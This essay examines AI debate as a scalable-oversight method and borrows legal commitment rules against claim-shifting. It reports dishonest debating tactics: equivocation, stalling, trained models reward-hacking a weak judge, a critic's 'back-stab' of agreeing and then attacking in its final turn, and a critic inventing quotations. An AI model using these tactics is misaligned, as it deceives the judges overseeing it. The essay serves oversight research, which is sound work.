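# Commitment rules against claim-shifting in AI debate: what pleading, amendment and preclusion law and its economics suggest

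## What is claim-shifting, and why does it defeat an AI debate?

AI debate is a method of scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems by people or models less capable than they are. Two systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a model, picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a training method. The systems debate many times and are rewarded for winning, in the hope that telling the truth turns out to be the winning strategy.

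AI debate is vulnerable to claim-shifting, which means changing a claim, its grounds or its meaning during an argument in order to escape a challenge. A debater that anticipates an attack can change what it claims, or keep the same words and change what they mean. The designers of AI debate ran into this problem within about a year of the first proposal, when they tried the debate game on each other. Courts have dealt with the same conduct for centuries and have built rules against it, and economists have studied how those rules affect litigants.

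### How narrowing exposes a lie

In an AI debate, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues rest the whole proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which they regard as a matter for experiment.

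"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes two weeks. The judge may never have thought about passports, but Alice had a reason to bring them up. The debate follows a single line of argument instead of listing every consideration for and against every destination, and the judge treats the outcome of that line as evidence about all the lines the debaters could have taken.

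Counting prime numbers shows the mechanism more exactly. Suppose Alice states how many primes lie in a huge range. The judge can add, and can test one number at a time, but cannot count through a billion of them. So Alice must also state the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts is false too. Bob points to a false one, Alice splits that half in two, and they repeat the process. A range of 2ⁿ numbers takes n splits, so about thirty rounds bring a billion numbers down to one, which the judge checks. Irving and colleagues prove more generally that, with perfect play and a judge capable only of quick calculations, debate can settle any problem that a computer could solve in a modest amount of memory, however long the computer would take.

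### Why the target has to hold still

All of this depends on Alice not changing her numbers once she has given them. For example, there are eight primes up to 20, four in each half of the range. Alice claims there are nine, with five in the lower half and four in the upper. Bob challenges the lower half. If Alice may then change her answer to four in the lower half and five in the upper, her total is still nine, but the claim Bob challenged is now true. If he turns to the upper half, she can move the error back. The judge follows only one path and always ends at a true statement, because the error is always in the half that nobody is examining.

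Irving and colleagues recognised this problem and proposed that a debater who switches arguments admits defeat. If Alice proposes Alaska, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice replies "Wait, no...Hawaii!", Bob should win because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. They apply the same idea to a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. Alice claims that a particular lemma contains the *first* mistake. This concedes that everything before the lemma is sound, so she cannot then work backwards through the proof, rejecting each earlier result that Bob cites in the lemma's defence.

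A small false statement also becomes hard to maintain when its author has to stand by it. OpenAI's announcement of the proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), describes two people arguing over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. Alice, who is honest, points out the cat's green eye. Bob says it is a blade of grass, but if that were true, there should be green above or below it, and there is none.

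Irving and colleagues also measured how much fixing the liar's claim helps the honest player in a toy version of the game. Two programs saw a handwritten digit, and the judge, a small image classifier, did not. The programs took turns revealing single pixels, whose values they could not falsify. The honest player tried to lead the judge to the right digit, and the liar tried to lead it to a wrong one. From six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the liar had to declare its false digit before play began, the honest player won 88.9% of the games. When the liar could leave its digit open, so that any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win, that fell to 74.4%. With four pixels it fell from 85.2% to 59.7%, and an honest player who moved first won barely more than half the time.

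That is a large effect from one declaration made in advance. But a digit has only ten possible labels, each with a single meaning, while a sentence can be read in more than one way.

### OpenAI's human debates of 2019

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried debates in words, with people in every role. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes two debaters who understood the question and a judge who did not. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse answer by whatever means worked. Beth Barnes, who ran much of the work, told Filan (2021) in an interview that the debaters had thought a good deal about physics, while the judges knew little about it and came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

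In the first debates, the debaters wrote free text in turns of up to 350 characters. The online judges hurried, so the team switched to better judges, who could question the debaters and spent around an hour on each debate. The results were still unreliable. The team then aimed for judges to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with no more than ten minutes to read and decide. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful conceptual thinking but little calculation. One asks whether the water level in a glass will rise, fall or stay the same when a floating ice cube with a large air pocket inside it melts.

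Dishonest debaters could survive without being good at physics by ignoring a question or complaining that it was too vague to answer. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still be unchanged if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant and added a new question. Barnes and colleagues read this as feigned misunderstanding, meant to stall and regain control of the conversation. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered, and the debates drifted into each side restating the best part of its case.

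Dishonest debaters also did damage by steering the debate. They could break the problem down in a misleading way and then say only true things within that breakdown. The honest debater tended to do worse if it spent its turns attacking that breakdown and never offered its own.

The team tried to hold debaters to their claims through precommitment, formal styles of argument, and several forms of recursion, which means narrowing a debate to one disputed sub-claim, then to a sub-claim of that, until the judge can decide. In each format, a debater held to a particular sentence could still choose what the sentence meant, and chose whatever suited the part of its argument under attack. These findings come from the team's experience, mostly of playing the game among themselves, and not from a measured comparison of formats. They show that the evasion happens and how it works, but not how often it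 would beat a trained judge.

### Same words, different meaning

Claim-shifting in which the words stay the same and the meaning changes is equivocation. Barnes and colleagues reduce it to a skeleton. The dishonest debater wants the judge to accept a false conclusion, Y, and argues in two steps:

1. X is true.
2. X implies Y.

X has two reasonable readings, X1 and X2. X1 is true but does not imply Y, while X2 implies Y but is false. If the honest debater attacks step 1, the claim that X is true, the dishonest debater replies that X meant X1. If the honest debater attacks step 2, the inference from X to Y, the dishonest debater gives a valid argument from X2 to Y. No single reading supports both steps, but the debate has narrowed to one step, so the judge hears only a correct defence of that step.

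A debater can shift a claim with a single ambiguous word. In one of the team's worked examples, a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater splits the range at 5 and says that two primes lie "between 5 and 10". This is true if "between" includes 5, since 5 and 7 both qualify, but then 5 is counted twice in the total. If "between" excludes 5, each prime is counted once, but the statement is false because only 7 is left.

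The iceberg argument from the real debates has the same form and is much harder to see through. An iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. Here X is "the displacement of the iceberg increases" and Y is "the water spills over".

Suppose the iceberg weighs as much as 900 litres of water. A floating object displaces its own weight in water, so 900 litres of the iceberg sit below the waterline, say 800 litres of ice and 100 litres of trapped air. The air then escapes and water takes its place. The iceberg weighs almost the same as before, so it must still displace 900 litres, now with ice alone. It sinks until the ice below the waterline has increased from 800 litres to 900. The total displacement has not changed, so nothing spills.

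The honest debater must now choose where to attack. If it denies that the displacement increases, the dishonest debater explains that "the iceberg" means the ice, and that more ice is under water than before. That is X1, and it is true. If the honest debater instead denies that the water spills over, the dishonest debater explains that "the iceberg" means the whole object, air included, and that if the whole object displaces more water, the level must rise. That is the step from X2 to Y, and it is valid. Either way, a judge who knows little physics sees a confident and accurate answer.

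Asking which meaning was intended works when a phrase has two readings, as Barnes and colleagues acknowledge, but the iceberg phrase had many more. "Displacement" could refer to water or to air. It could mean the volume of ice below the waterline or the volume of water that the ice's weight pushes aside, and "weight" has two defensible senses of its own. Under the team's rules at that point, each side had 250 characters for its whole argument in a round, and other terms needed clarifying too. If at least two readings remain when the space runs out, the dishonest debater can still switch between them. The honest debater can also try to show the judge that the main argument needed the claim to establish more than it does under the reading now being defended. The team found that this sometimes worked, but not reliably.

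A theoretical version of the problem suggests that better drafting would not remove it. The debate is about a long computation whose state at any moment is too large to write down within the whole debate. The dishonest debater describes the state at the start, the middle and the end, but each description is partial and so fits a vast number of possible states. Many readings of the middle state follow correctly from the start, and many others lead correctly to the end, but no reading does both. Whichever half the honest debater challenges, the dishonest debater can choose a reading that makes that half correct, and no manageable number of clarifying questions will locate the error. The halving argument for primes worked because a count is short enough to state in full.

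The team responded by letting a debater question a copy of its opponent saved from earlier in the debate, before the opponent knew what the debater would attack.

### AI debate in 2026

AI models now act as the debaters, and often as the judge, with some encouraging results. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition mathematics, using a weaker model as the judge that set its rewards. When the model only wrote solutions, it learned to fool the judge, and its rewards kept rising after its accuracy had peaked at 72.6% and begun to decline. When the same model also played a critic attacking the solutions, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the solution-only peak and training on true answers.

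*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, while hearing from a single expert advocate brought no gain. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed, and some became less accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate clearly helped on code and logic problems for three of five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, the critic could tell right answers from wrong better than the judge could, and the judge checked what the critic said. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that extra rounds make a judge harder to fool, but that optimizing both sides did no better than optimizing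 the proposer against a fixed critic.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives rules under which honest play is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, provided that the question can be broken into parts so that the answer does not depend on small errors in any of them. This condition is partly meant to deal with obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl and colleagues, 2025) relies on a similar condition in its outline of how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe.

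Most of the training evidence comes from mathematics, code and logic, which leave the least room for equivocation because their terms are precise and someone can check the answer. The tasks for which people most want debate, such as open-ended research and questions of judgment, are full of ambiguous terms like "displacement".

Claim-shifting has appeared in trained models. Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics problems, with the critic speaking last. In the four-turn version, the critic learned to agree at first, with remarks like "the proposal appears correct", and then denounce the same proposal in its final turn, when the proposer could not reply. The researchers call this the back-stab. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, even though the solutions kept improving.

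Proposer-and-critic formats fix only one side's claims, which may matter. The proposer finishes its solution before the critic responds. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an informal account of the Google work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute the critic's advantage to this order, because the critic can adapt its attack to a finished answer, while the answer has to survive whatever attack the critic picks. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the critic needed a word limit to stop it from overwhelming the judge. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it even invented quotations from its opponent. Speaking second is not the only possible cause, since the critic was also rewarded purely for getting solutions rejected.

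### Four kinds of change

Debaters change their position in different ways, and a rule that stops one of them may do nothing about another.

**Equivocation** changes a claim's meaning but not its wording, so comparing transcripts will not catch it. Somebody has to establish what the iceberg sentence meant when the debater first used it and show that the later defence needs a different meaning.

**Swapping grounds** is visible in the transcript. Alice drops Alaska for Hawaii, or a critic that endorsed a solution later attacks it. A debater may even keep the same conclusion but change the reason for it, so a losing argument can go on indefinitely. An old rule in American competitive policy debate bars speakers from introducing new arguments in the closing speeches. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), a post by a former school debater who had seen an early presentation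 of the back-stab project, recommends that AI debate adopt this rule. Elasky and colleagues forbid their debaters to change sides within a round.

**Refusing to be specific** involves no contradiction, because the debater never says anything definite enough to contradict. Examples include the question about what "the density varying" means and the reply that a claim is "framed in the wrong way". A rule against inconsistency cannot apply to this conduct, but a rule about silence can. For instance, a debater who will not say whether a claim is true could be barred from using it later.

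A debater that honestly corrects itself, after making a slip or learning something from its opponent, looks from outside much like one that is swapping grounds. Irving and colleagues knew that their rule would punish such corrections, and called the rule unnatural for a human discussion in which both sides learn. They defend it by saying they care about the end point of training, where each debater already opens with its best argument and has nothing to correct. Real systems operate well short of that point. And if every retraction loses the game, a debater that has made an innocent mistake does best to defend it. Irving and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they suggest a variant with a fresh agent at each step, which would have no motive to defend an earlier agent's "unintentional misstatement". The more lenient 2019 rules let a debater concede an objection, which then became part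 of its own argument.

### Why a judge cannot punish every ambiguity

Barnes and colleagues reject the idea of ruling against any debater whose claim turns out to have two meanings, because the honest debater will say ambiguous things too. Both debaters have the same 250 characters and the same unfamiliar concepts to explain, and when the subject is too large to describe in full, every description is ambiguous. The penalty would therefore fall on both sides alike and would not help the judge decide who is right.

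Such a penalty would also reward critics for nitpicking the wording of problems. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained learned to do this, asking for instance whether a question about numbers meant real or complex ones. This seldom won a majority of the judge's votes, but it would win far more often under a rule that treated ambiguity as defeat.

Carro and colleagues used a milder rule, which required each debater to keep every argument consistent with one general stance on the topic. The rule was partly meant to stop debaters from exploiting loose language until both were saying the same thing in different words. It also applied to the single advocates, so it cannot explain why only the debates helped.

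A debate therefore needs a rule that separates evasion from ordinary imprecision and from honest repair. This commitment rule must settle which statements bind a party and from when, what excuses a change, and what penalty an unexcused change carries. Litigation has long-standing answers to these questions. A **pleading** is the formal statement of claims or defences with which a party opens a lawsuit. An **amendment** is a permitted change to an earlier formal statement. **Preclusion** bars a party from suing again over the same dispute, or from reopening a question that a court has already decided. In AI debate as Irving and colleagues first described it, the answers that both sides state at the start are the counterpart to pleadings, and any attempt at amendment counts as surrender. Nothing resembles preclusion, because each debate is an independent game, so a debater that wins one debate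 on one meaning of a word may argue from a different meaning in the next.

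## When do courts let a party change its case before judgment?

Irving and colleagues proposed that a debater who switches arguments in an AI debate should lose. English common-law courts once had a similar rule. They made the parties exchange written statements until a single point remained in dispute, and a party that changed its position during the exchange could lose the case. US federal courts now let a party open with contradictory positions and revise them easily at first, but they require a better reason for each change as the case goes on.

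### One issue and no departure

A common-law lawsuit opened with the plaintiff's declaration, which set out the facts and the wrong. The defendant could deny a fact, which sent that fact to a jury. It could demur, which meant accepting the facts for the sake of argument and asking the judges to rule that those facts gave the plaintiff no right to win. Or it could admit the facts and add a new one that excused it, such as that the plaintiff had since forgiven the debt. The plaintiff then had the same choices in answering the new fact, and the exchange continued until one side denied a fact or demurred. The court then decided that one issue. Any fact a party left unanswered counted as admitted.

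This is close to recursion in AI debate, and it likewise needed a rule to stop parties from shifting their claims. The rule against departure barred a party from abandoning in a later pleading the ground it had taken in an earlier one. Lawyers' textbooks illustrated it with a man who had bound himself to obey an arbitrators' award if they delivered it to him by a certain day. When the other side sued, he pleaded that the arbitrators had made no award. The plaintiff replied that they had made one and delivered it on time. The man then answered that it had come late, which meant that there was an award after all. He had therefore departed from his first plea, and the plaintiff could win on that ground even if the award really had come late.

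The rule stopped evasion, but a party had to choose its position before it knew what evidence the other side held, and an honest party that chose badly lost a good case. Defendants also learned to protect themselves by pleading vaguely. In many kinds of lawsuit they could plead the "general issue", a broad denial that let them prove any of several defences at trial and gave the plaintiff almost no notice of which. English judges restricted the general issue in 1834 and required precise pleas again, and the courts then had to deal with many disputes about the wording of pleadings. New York replaced the system by statute in 1848, and England did so in the 1870s.

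Beerdsen (2025), in *Strategy for Strategy's Sake*, recounts how Roscoe Pound told the American Bar Association in 1906 that contentious procedure "turns litigation into a game". Pound objected that lawyers won by catching each other in mistakes while the judge merely umpired. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which took effect in US federal courts in 1938, addressed much of this complaint. They made pleadings easy to change and gave each side the right to obtain documents and testimony from the other before trial (discovery). Beerdsen argues that gamesmanship survived anyway, often through the rules meant to end it, and that it favours parties who can afford skilled lawyers.

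### What a party must say at the start

*Title III. Pleadings and Motions (Rules 7-16)* of the Federal Rules requires a plaintiff to give only a short and plain account of its claim. The defendant must admit or deny each allegation and state its defences. A denial must address the substance of the allegation, and a defendant who disputes only part of it must admit the rest. If the defendant says it does not know whether an allegation is true, the court treats this as a denial. If the defendant does not respond to an allegation, it admits it, except as to the amount of damages.

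A party that receives a pleading too vague to answer can ask the court to order a clearer one. It must ask before it responds, and it must point out the defects and the details it wants. If the court orders a clearer pleading and the other side does not comply within 14 days, the court may strike the original. This procedure would not have helped the dishonest debater in OpenAI's 2019 trials who asked what "the density varying" meant while adding a new question, because the debater would have had to ask at the outset and say exactly what was missing. An honest debater could use it to make an opponent choose a meaning for "displacement" before the argument started.

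The Federal Rules differ most sharply from the common law in Rule 8(d), which lets a party state as many claims or defences as it has, "regardless of consistency". In an example lawyers often use, a man accused of returning a borrowed kettle with a crack in it may plead that he never borrowed it, that it was already cracked, and that he returned it whole. The rule helps a patient who wakes from an operation with an injury and does not know whether the surgeon or the anaesthetist caused it. Making her choose one on the first day would often protect whichever of them was at fault. Each version still needs a reasonable basis, since Rule 11 requires a lawyer to inquire before signing.

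Contradiction of this kind does much less harm than claim-shifting because the opponent sees all the versions at once. In the argument that Barnes and colleagues reduced to a skeleton, X has one reading that is true but proves nothing and another that would prove the conclusion but is false. A debater who shifts claims holds back the second reading until the first has failed. If the debater instead had to plead both readings as separate alternatives, the opponent could show that the first does not support the conclusion and that the second is false, and the debater would have no other reading to fall back on.

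A defendant must raise a few defences in its first response or lose them: that the court has no power over it personally, that the plaintiff sued in the wrong district, or that the court papers were not properly delivered. It can argue as late as the trial that the plaintiff's facts, even if true, give no right to win. An objection that the court may not hear this type of case at all never expires. These deadlines roughly reflect how much harm a delay would do. A defendant who knows on the first day that it is in the wrong court has no good reason to wait a year before saying so. The last objection stays open because the parties' failure to object cannot give a court authority over a type of case it may not hear.

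### Changes become harder as trial approaches

Under Rule 15, each party may amend its pleading once without permission, usually within 21 days of serving it or of receiving the other side's response. After that it needs the opponent's written consent or the court's permission, which the court should "freely give" when justice requires.

Justice Arthur Goldberg explained what this means in *Foman v. Davis* (1962). A woman said her father had agreed to leave no will if she cared for her mother, so that she would inherit a share of his estate by law. She provided the care, but he left his property to his second wife. The trial court dismissed her claim because the agreement was oral and the law required it to be in writing. The next day she asked to amend her complaint to claim the value of her care instead. The court refused without giving a reason, and the Supreme Court reversed. Goldberg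 listed the kinds of reasons that would have justified a refusal: undue delay, bad faith, repeated failure to fix the problem with earlier amendments, undue harm to the opponent, and an amendment that would fail anyway. The daughter had changed her legal theory but kept the same facts, which is among the least harmful ways to change a case.

Courts sometimes let a party reverse its position on a central fact. LexPlug's *Beeck v. Aquaslide 'N' Dive Corp* describes the case of a man who was severely injured on a water slide in 1972. Investigators for three insurance companies concluded that Aquaslide had made the slide, and Aquaslide admitted this in its answer. More than a year later, the company's president inspected the slide and found that another company had made it. By then, the time for suing another manufacturer had apparently run out. The trial judge still let Aquaslide withdraw its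 admission, and the appeals court upheld that decision in 1977 because Aquaslide had relied on the investigations in good faith. A jury then found that Aquaslide had not made the slide, so a strict commitment rule would have held the company liable for another manufacturer's product.

A party's freedom to amend is limited even early in a case. In *December rule changes for the federal courts*, Maley reports a 2025 appeal, *Lewis v. AbbVie*, in which the plaintiff used the one amendment he could make without permission after the defendant's first motion to dismiss. When the defendant moved to dismiss again, the plaintiff defended his complaint and asked, as a fallback, to amend it again. The trial judge dismissed the case for good, and the appeals court upheld the decision.

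Rule 16 makes changes harder still. Early in the case, the judge issues a scheduling order that sets a deadline for amending pleadings. A party that wants to amend after the deadline must show good cause, which courts mostly take to mean diligence. The emphasis shifts from whether the change would hurt the opponent to whether the party could have made it sooner. Suppose the deadline is in June. A plaintiff who receives a revealing memo in September and asks to amend in October has a good chance. If she received the memo in March and left it unread, she probably has no chance, even if the amendment would do the defendant little harm.

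Shortly before trial, the judge holds a final conference and issues an order listing the issues the parties will try. This order then governs the case in place of the pleadings, and the judge may modify it "only to prevent manifest injustice". If both sides litigate an issue at trial that neither pleaded, and neither objects, the court treats it as if it had been in the pleadings. A party that objects can keep the issue out by showing that the issue would cause it real harm.

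Two changes over these months justify stricter treatment. The opponent has spent money preparing for the current version of the case, and after discovery closes it can no longer question witnesses about a new one. Meanwhile, the party seeking the change has had access to the other side's documents and witnesses, so its claim that it could not have known the relevant facts earlier becomes less believable. The first reason applies well to AI debate, since a debater with one turn left is in much the same position as a litigant after discovery. The second is weaker there, because debaters often have all the evidence at the start and mainly learn the opponent's arguments during the debate.

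### Concessions and sworn answers

Separate rules cover statements of fact. A judicial admission is a formal concession that removes a fact from dispute. A party can make one in a pleading, in an agreement between the parties or in answer to a formal request. The opponent then need not prove the fact, and the party that conceded it may not offer evidence against it. An ordinary damaging remark is far less binding. If a driver tells a friend that he ran a red light, the other side can repeat this to the jury, but the driver can still explain that he was confused or joking. If his answer to the complaint admits that he ran the light, he has to amend the answer before he may argue otherwise, as Aquaslide did.

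Courts generally require a judicial admission to be deliberate, clear and unambiguous. This protects people from losing a case through a clumsy phrase, but it also means that vaguer parties make fewer binding admissions. Courts also do not normally treat one of a party's alternative pleadings as an admission against another, because that would penalize parties for pleading in the alternative, which Rule 8(d) allows.

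The sham-affidavit rule deals with contradictory sworn statements. Before trial, lawyers may question a witness under oath in a deposition. One side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on the ground that no genuine dispute of fact remains. Suppose a worker testifies in a deposition that nobody warned her supervisor about a broken guard rail. When the employer asks for summary judgment, she files an affidavit, a written sworn statement, saying that she warned him herself. If courts accepted both statements at face value, anyone willing to contradict their own testimony could always create a factual dispute and avoid summary judgment.

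Courts disregard a party's affidavit that contradicts her earlier deposition testimony unless she explains the contradiction. New evidence or a confusing deposition question may be enough of an explanation. The rule does not cover an affidavit that only clears up an ambiguous answer. Courts favor the deposition largely because a hostile lawyer could press her on her answers at the time, while her own lawyer probably drafted the affidavit after seeing what gap it had to fill. The rule applies only if the judge decides that the statements really conflict, and a careful drafter can often make a reversal look like a clarification.

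The Supreme Court's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* would revise the rule on witnesses' earlier statements, with a planned effective date of December 1, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note* explains that parties could use any inconsistent earlier statement by a testifying witness as evidence of what happened, not only to attack the witness's credibility. A witness could still change the story at trial, but the jury could accept the earlier version as true.

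### The insurers who reversed themselves

In *Harbor Insurance Company v. Continental Bank Corporation* (1990), Judge Richard Posner dealt with two companies that kept their conclusion but reversed their reason for it. Continental, a large Chicago bank, had bought $1 billion of loans from another bank, Penn Square, and most of them proved uncollectible. Continental collapsed, and although a federal agency rescued it, its stock became almost worthless. Investors who had bought its stock shortly before the collapse sued the bank and its directors for hiding the bad news.

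Continental had insurance for claims against its directors and officers. Harbor covered the first $15 million and Allstate the next $10 million. The policy applied to losses from directors' wrongful acts if Continental's charter required or permitted the bank to indemnify them (bear the cost for them). The charter permitted this for directors who had acted in good faith.

While the investors' suits were pending, the insurers asked a federal court to declare that they owed nothing. They alleged that the directors' conduct had been so egregious that federal and state law would forbid Continental to indemnify them. A year later, Continental settled with the investors for $17.5 million and claimed $15 million from Harbor and $2.5 million from Allstate. The insurers now argued that the directors had done nothing wrong and Continental had therefore settled too hastily. The trial judge considered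 the insurers' original complaint irrelevant and did not let the jury see it. The jury found for the insurers.

Continental could recover only if the directors' conduct was bad enough to expose them to liability but not so bad that the law forbade indemnity. The insurers first argued that the conduct was too bad for indemnity, then that it was not bad enough for liability. Either argument would have defeated the claim, but both could not be true of the same conduct. Anything Continental said in the directors' favour to rebut the first argument also helped the insurers make the second. The false count of primes has the same form, because the error always moves to the half that nobody is examining.

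Continental relied on an old doctrine called "mend the hold", a phrase that Posner traced to nineteenth-century wrestling, where it meant getting a better grip on an opponent. The Supreme Court had used the doctrine in 1877 against a railroad that failed to make a shipment. The railroad tried to prove that it had lacked the cars. After the evidence closed, it suggested for the first time that the shipment would have broken a Sunday-closing law, and the Court refused to consider the new defense. In *Larson v. Johnson*, a 1953 Illinois case, a defendant first said that fraud had induced the contract, then dropped this and said that the contract was too indefinite to enforce. The court did not allow the substitution.

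Posner saw that mend the hold, as a general rule of procedure, conflicts with the Federal Rules. Under those rules the pleadings only start discovery, and both sides should expect to change their positions as a result of it. Their positions often settle only with the final pretrial order, "sometimes on the very eve of trial". The doctrine reflects an older idea of litigation, in which a party has everything in order when it files its first pleading. Posner found a better basis for it in contract law, which requires the parties to deal with each other in good faith. A party acts in bad faith if it invents a defence to avoid performing a contract, puts the other side to the expense of defeating it and then tries another, but not if it changes position because of facts that were not available before.

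Posner therefore ordered a new trial. The judge should tell the jury that the insurers could change their original defence only if the change rested on new information they could not have obtained when they filed that defence, or on other changed circumstances to which they could respond in good faith. The jury should also see the old complaint, partly so that Continental could confront the insurers' witnesses with it.

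The insurers' excuse was that they could not have known what happened, so they had copied the investors' allegations without checking them. Posner thought this a poor way to treat a customer. He also noted Continental's argument that nothing in discovery had prompted the reversal, and that the insurers had changed course only after the trial court "threw cold water on their argument". A party has a reason to revise its claims about the directors when it learns something about them, but not when it learns only that the judge dislikes its argument. The test separates these two cases fairly well.

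*Harbor* gives the test only limited support. The appeals court did not find that the insurers had broken the rule, and the exception for new information came from a concession by Continental, which sensibly did not argue for a stricter rule. Posner left open whether the doctrine applies outside contract cases and whether it would have stopped the insurers from pleading both positions at the start.

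The test also needs adjustment for AI debate. A capable model that makes an algebra mistake could have found it earlier by checking its work, so the exception, read literally, would not cover an honest correction made after an opponent points out the mistake.

### How far the duty to keep one's ground extends

Posner (2012), in *Ryerson Inc. v. Federal Insurance Company*, declined to extend the rule against changing grounds to positions taken before the lawsuit. Ryerson had sold a group of subsidiaries for $29 million. The buyer sued, saying that Ryerson had concealed a threat by one subsidiary's largest customer to stop buying, and Ryerson settled by returning $8.5 million. Ryerson's insurer refused to cover that amount on one ground, but won in court on another, that returning money obtained by alleged fraud is not a "loss". Ryerson objected that the insurer had "mended its hold", meaning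 that it had changed its ground for refusing to pay.

Posner held that Illinois law does not confine a defendant to the defences it announced before anyone sued. He reasoned that a defendant cannot know how best to defend itself until it reads the complaint, and should not have to pay lawyers to think of every defence to a suit that may never come. Under a stricter rule, he argued, insurers would stop giving reasons for refusing claims because those reasons would bind them, and customers left to guess would file lawsuits, many of them groundless.

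Ryerson had also suffered no harm from the change, because the insurer, when it first refused, had reserved the right to add further grounds. Posner wrote that using the doctrine to bar a valid defence in those circumstances is "overkill". It is sensible to consider the absence of harm, but the reservation is a less convincing reason. Reserving the right to change position takes only a sentence, so if that were always enough, every insurer would do it in every letter and every AI debater would learn to do it at the start of a debate.

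Courts can also apply mend the hold against plaintiffs. In *Williamson + Company, LLC v. AML & Associates* (Shadur, 2009), Williamson was trying to recover $400,000 that AML had improperly obtained. Williamson had signed an agreement to look only to AML for the money and to release another firm, Residential. It sued AML for breaking the agreement and won an order of default. It then amended its complaint to allege that the agreement had been void from the start, which would have let it pursue Residential as well. Judge Milton Shadur called the new complaint a "moving target" and dismissed the case against Residential. Williamson had needed the agreement to be valid against one defendant and void against the other. Its second amended complaint also undid an earlier ruling that could have kept its claim against Residential alive.

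### After an amendment, and after judgment

Once a party properly amends a pleading, the new version replaces the old. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Royal Canin U. S. A., Inc. v. Wullschleger* (2025). Anastasia Wullschleger bought expensive prescription dog food and later learned that it contained no medicine. She sued the maker in a Missouri court under state and federal law. The federal claims allowed the company to move the case to federal court. She then deleted those claims and asked to return to state court, and the justices unanimously agreed that she could. The amended complaint now defined the case, and the original, in the words of a leading treatise they quoted, "no longer performs any function". With no federal claim left, the federal court had lost its authority over the state claims.

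The company pointed to a footnote in an earlier decision, which had warned that plaintiffs might manipulate their claims this way to choose their court. The justices replied that the footnote had nothing to do with what that decision settled. The law firm Dechert's *Post-Removal Complaint Amendments Can Divest Federal Court Jurisdiction* (2025) warns that plaintiffs may now change their claims for this purpose months or years into a case. However, the ruling concerns which complaint determines a court's authority, and an opponent can usually still show the jury what the earlier complaint alleged. Most federal courts hold that a concession in a replaced pleading is no longer binding but becomes ordinary evidence, which the party can try to explain.

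The easy standard for amending a complaint applies only until final judgment. In *BLOM Bank SAL v. Honickman*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2025, victims of Hamas attacks and their families sued a bank for aiding the attackers by serving customers allegedly linked to Hamas. The bank said repeatedly that the complaint lacked the necessary facts. The plaintiffs insisted that they would stand by it and told the judge they would not ask to amend if it was dismissed. The trial court dismissed the complaint for good. An appeals court found that the judge had applied too strict a standard, but that the complaint also failed under the right one. The plaintiffs then asked the trial court to reopen the case so they could add facts.

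The plaintiffs relied on Rule 60(b)(6), which lets a court set aside a final judgment for reasons that more specific provisions do not cover. The appeals court thought the trial judge should weigh the finality of judgments against Rule 15's generous policy on amendments. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the plaintiffs first had to show "extraordinary circumstances" for reopening the case, and only then could they benefit from the easy standard for amendments. The daughter in *Foman* had also asked to amend after a judgment, but she asked the next day, under a different rule that briefly suspends the judgment's finality.

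Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but disagreed with blaming the plaintiffs for declining to amend. They believed their complaint was good enough and used their right to appeal. If that choice automatically counts against plaintiffs, they will hesitate to appeal even when they have reason to think they are right. She added that plaintiffs could be expected to be cautious about alleging more facts that connect a bank to terrorism. A debater that declines to revise a claim because it believes the claim is true deserves similar consideration, though a judge would find it hard to tell that debater from one that is merely stubborn.

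### The four variables of a commitment rule

Each of these rules sets out what binds a party, when it becomes binding, what excuses a change, and what the sanction is for an unexcused change.

| Rule | What binds | From when | What excuses a change | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-law ban on departure | The ground taken in a plea | The plea itself | Very little | Often loss of the case |
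| Rule 15 | The current pleading | About three weeks after service or the response | Almost any honest reason, without undue delay or harm | The court refuses the change |
| Rule 16, scheduling order | The current pleading | The deadline for amendments | Good cause, chiefly diligence | The court refuses the change |
| Rule 16, final pretrial order | The list of issues for trial | Shortly before trial | Manifest injustice | The new issue stays out |
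| Judicial admission | A clear concession of fact | The concession | Leave to withdraw or amend it | No contrary evidence |
| Contradictory affidavit | Sworn answers to an opponent's questions | The deposition | A credible explanation | The court ignores the affidavit |
| Mend the hold, as in *Harbor* | The ground for not performing a contract | The first pleading | New information or changed circumstances | Loss of the new defence |
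| Rule 60(b)(6) | The final judgment | Its entry | Extraordinary circumstances | The case stays closed |

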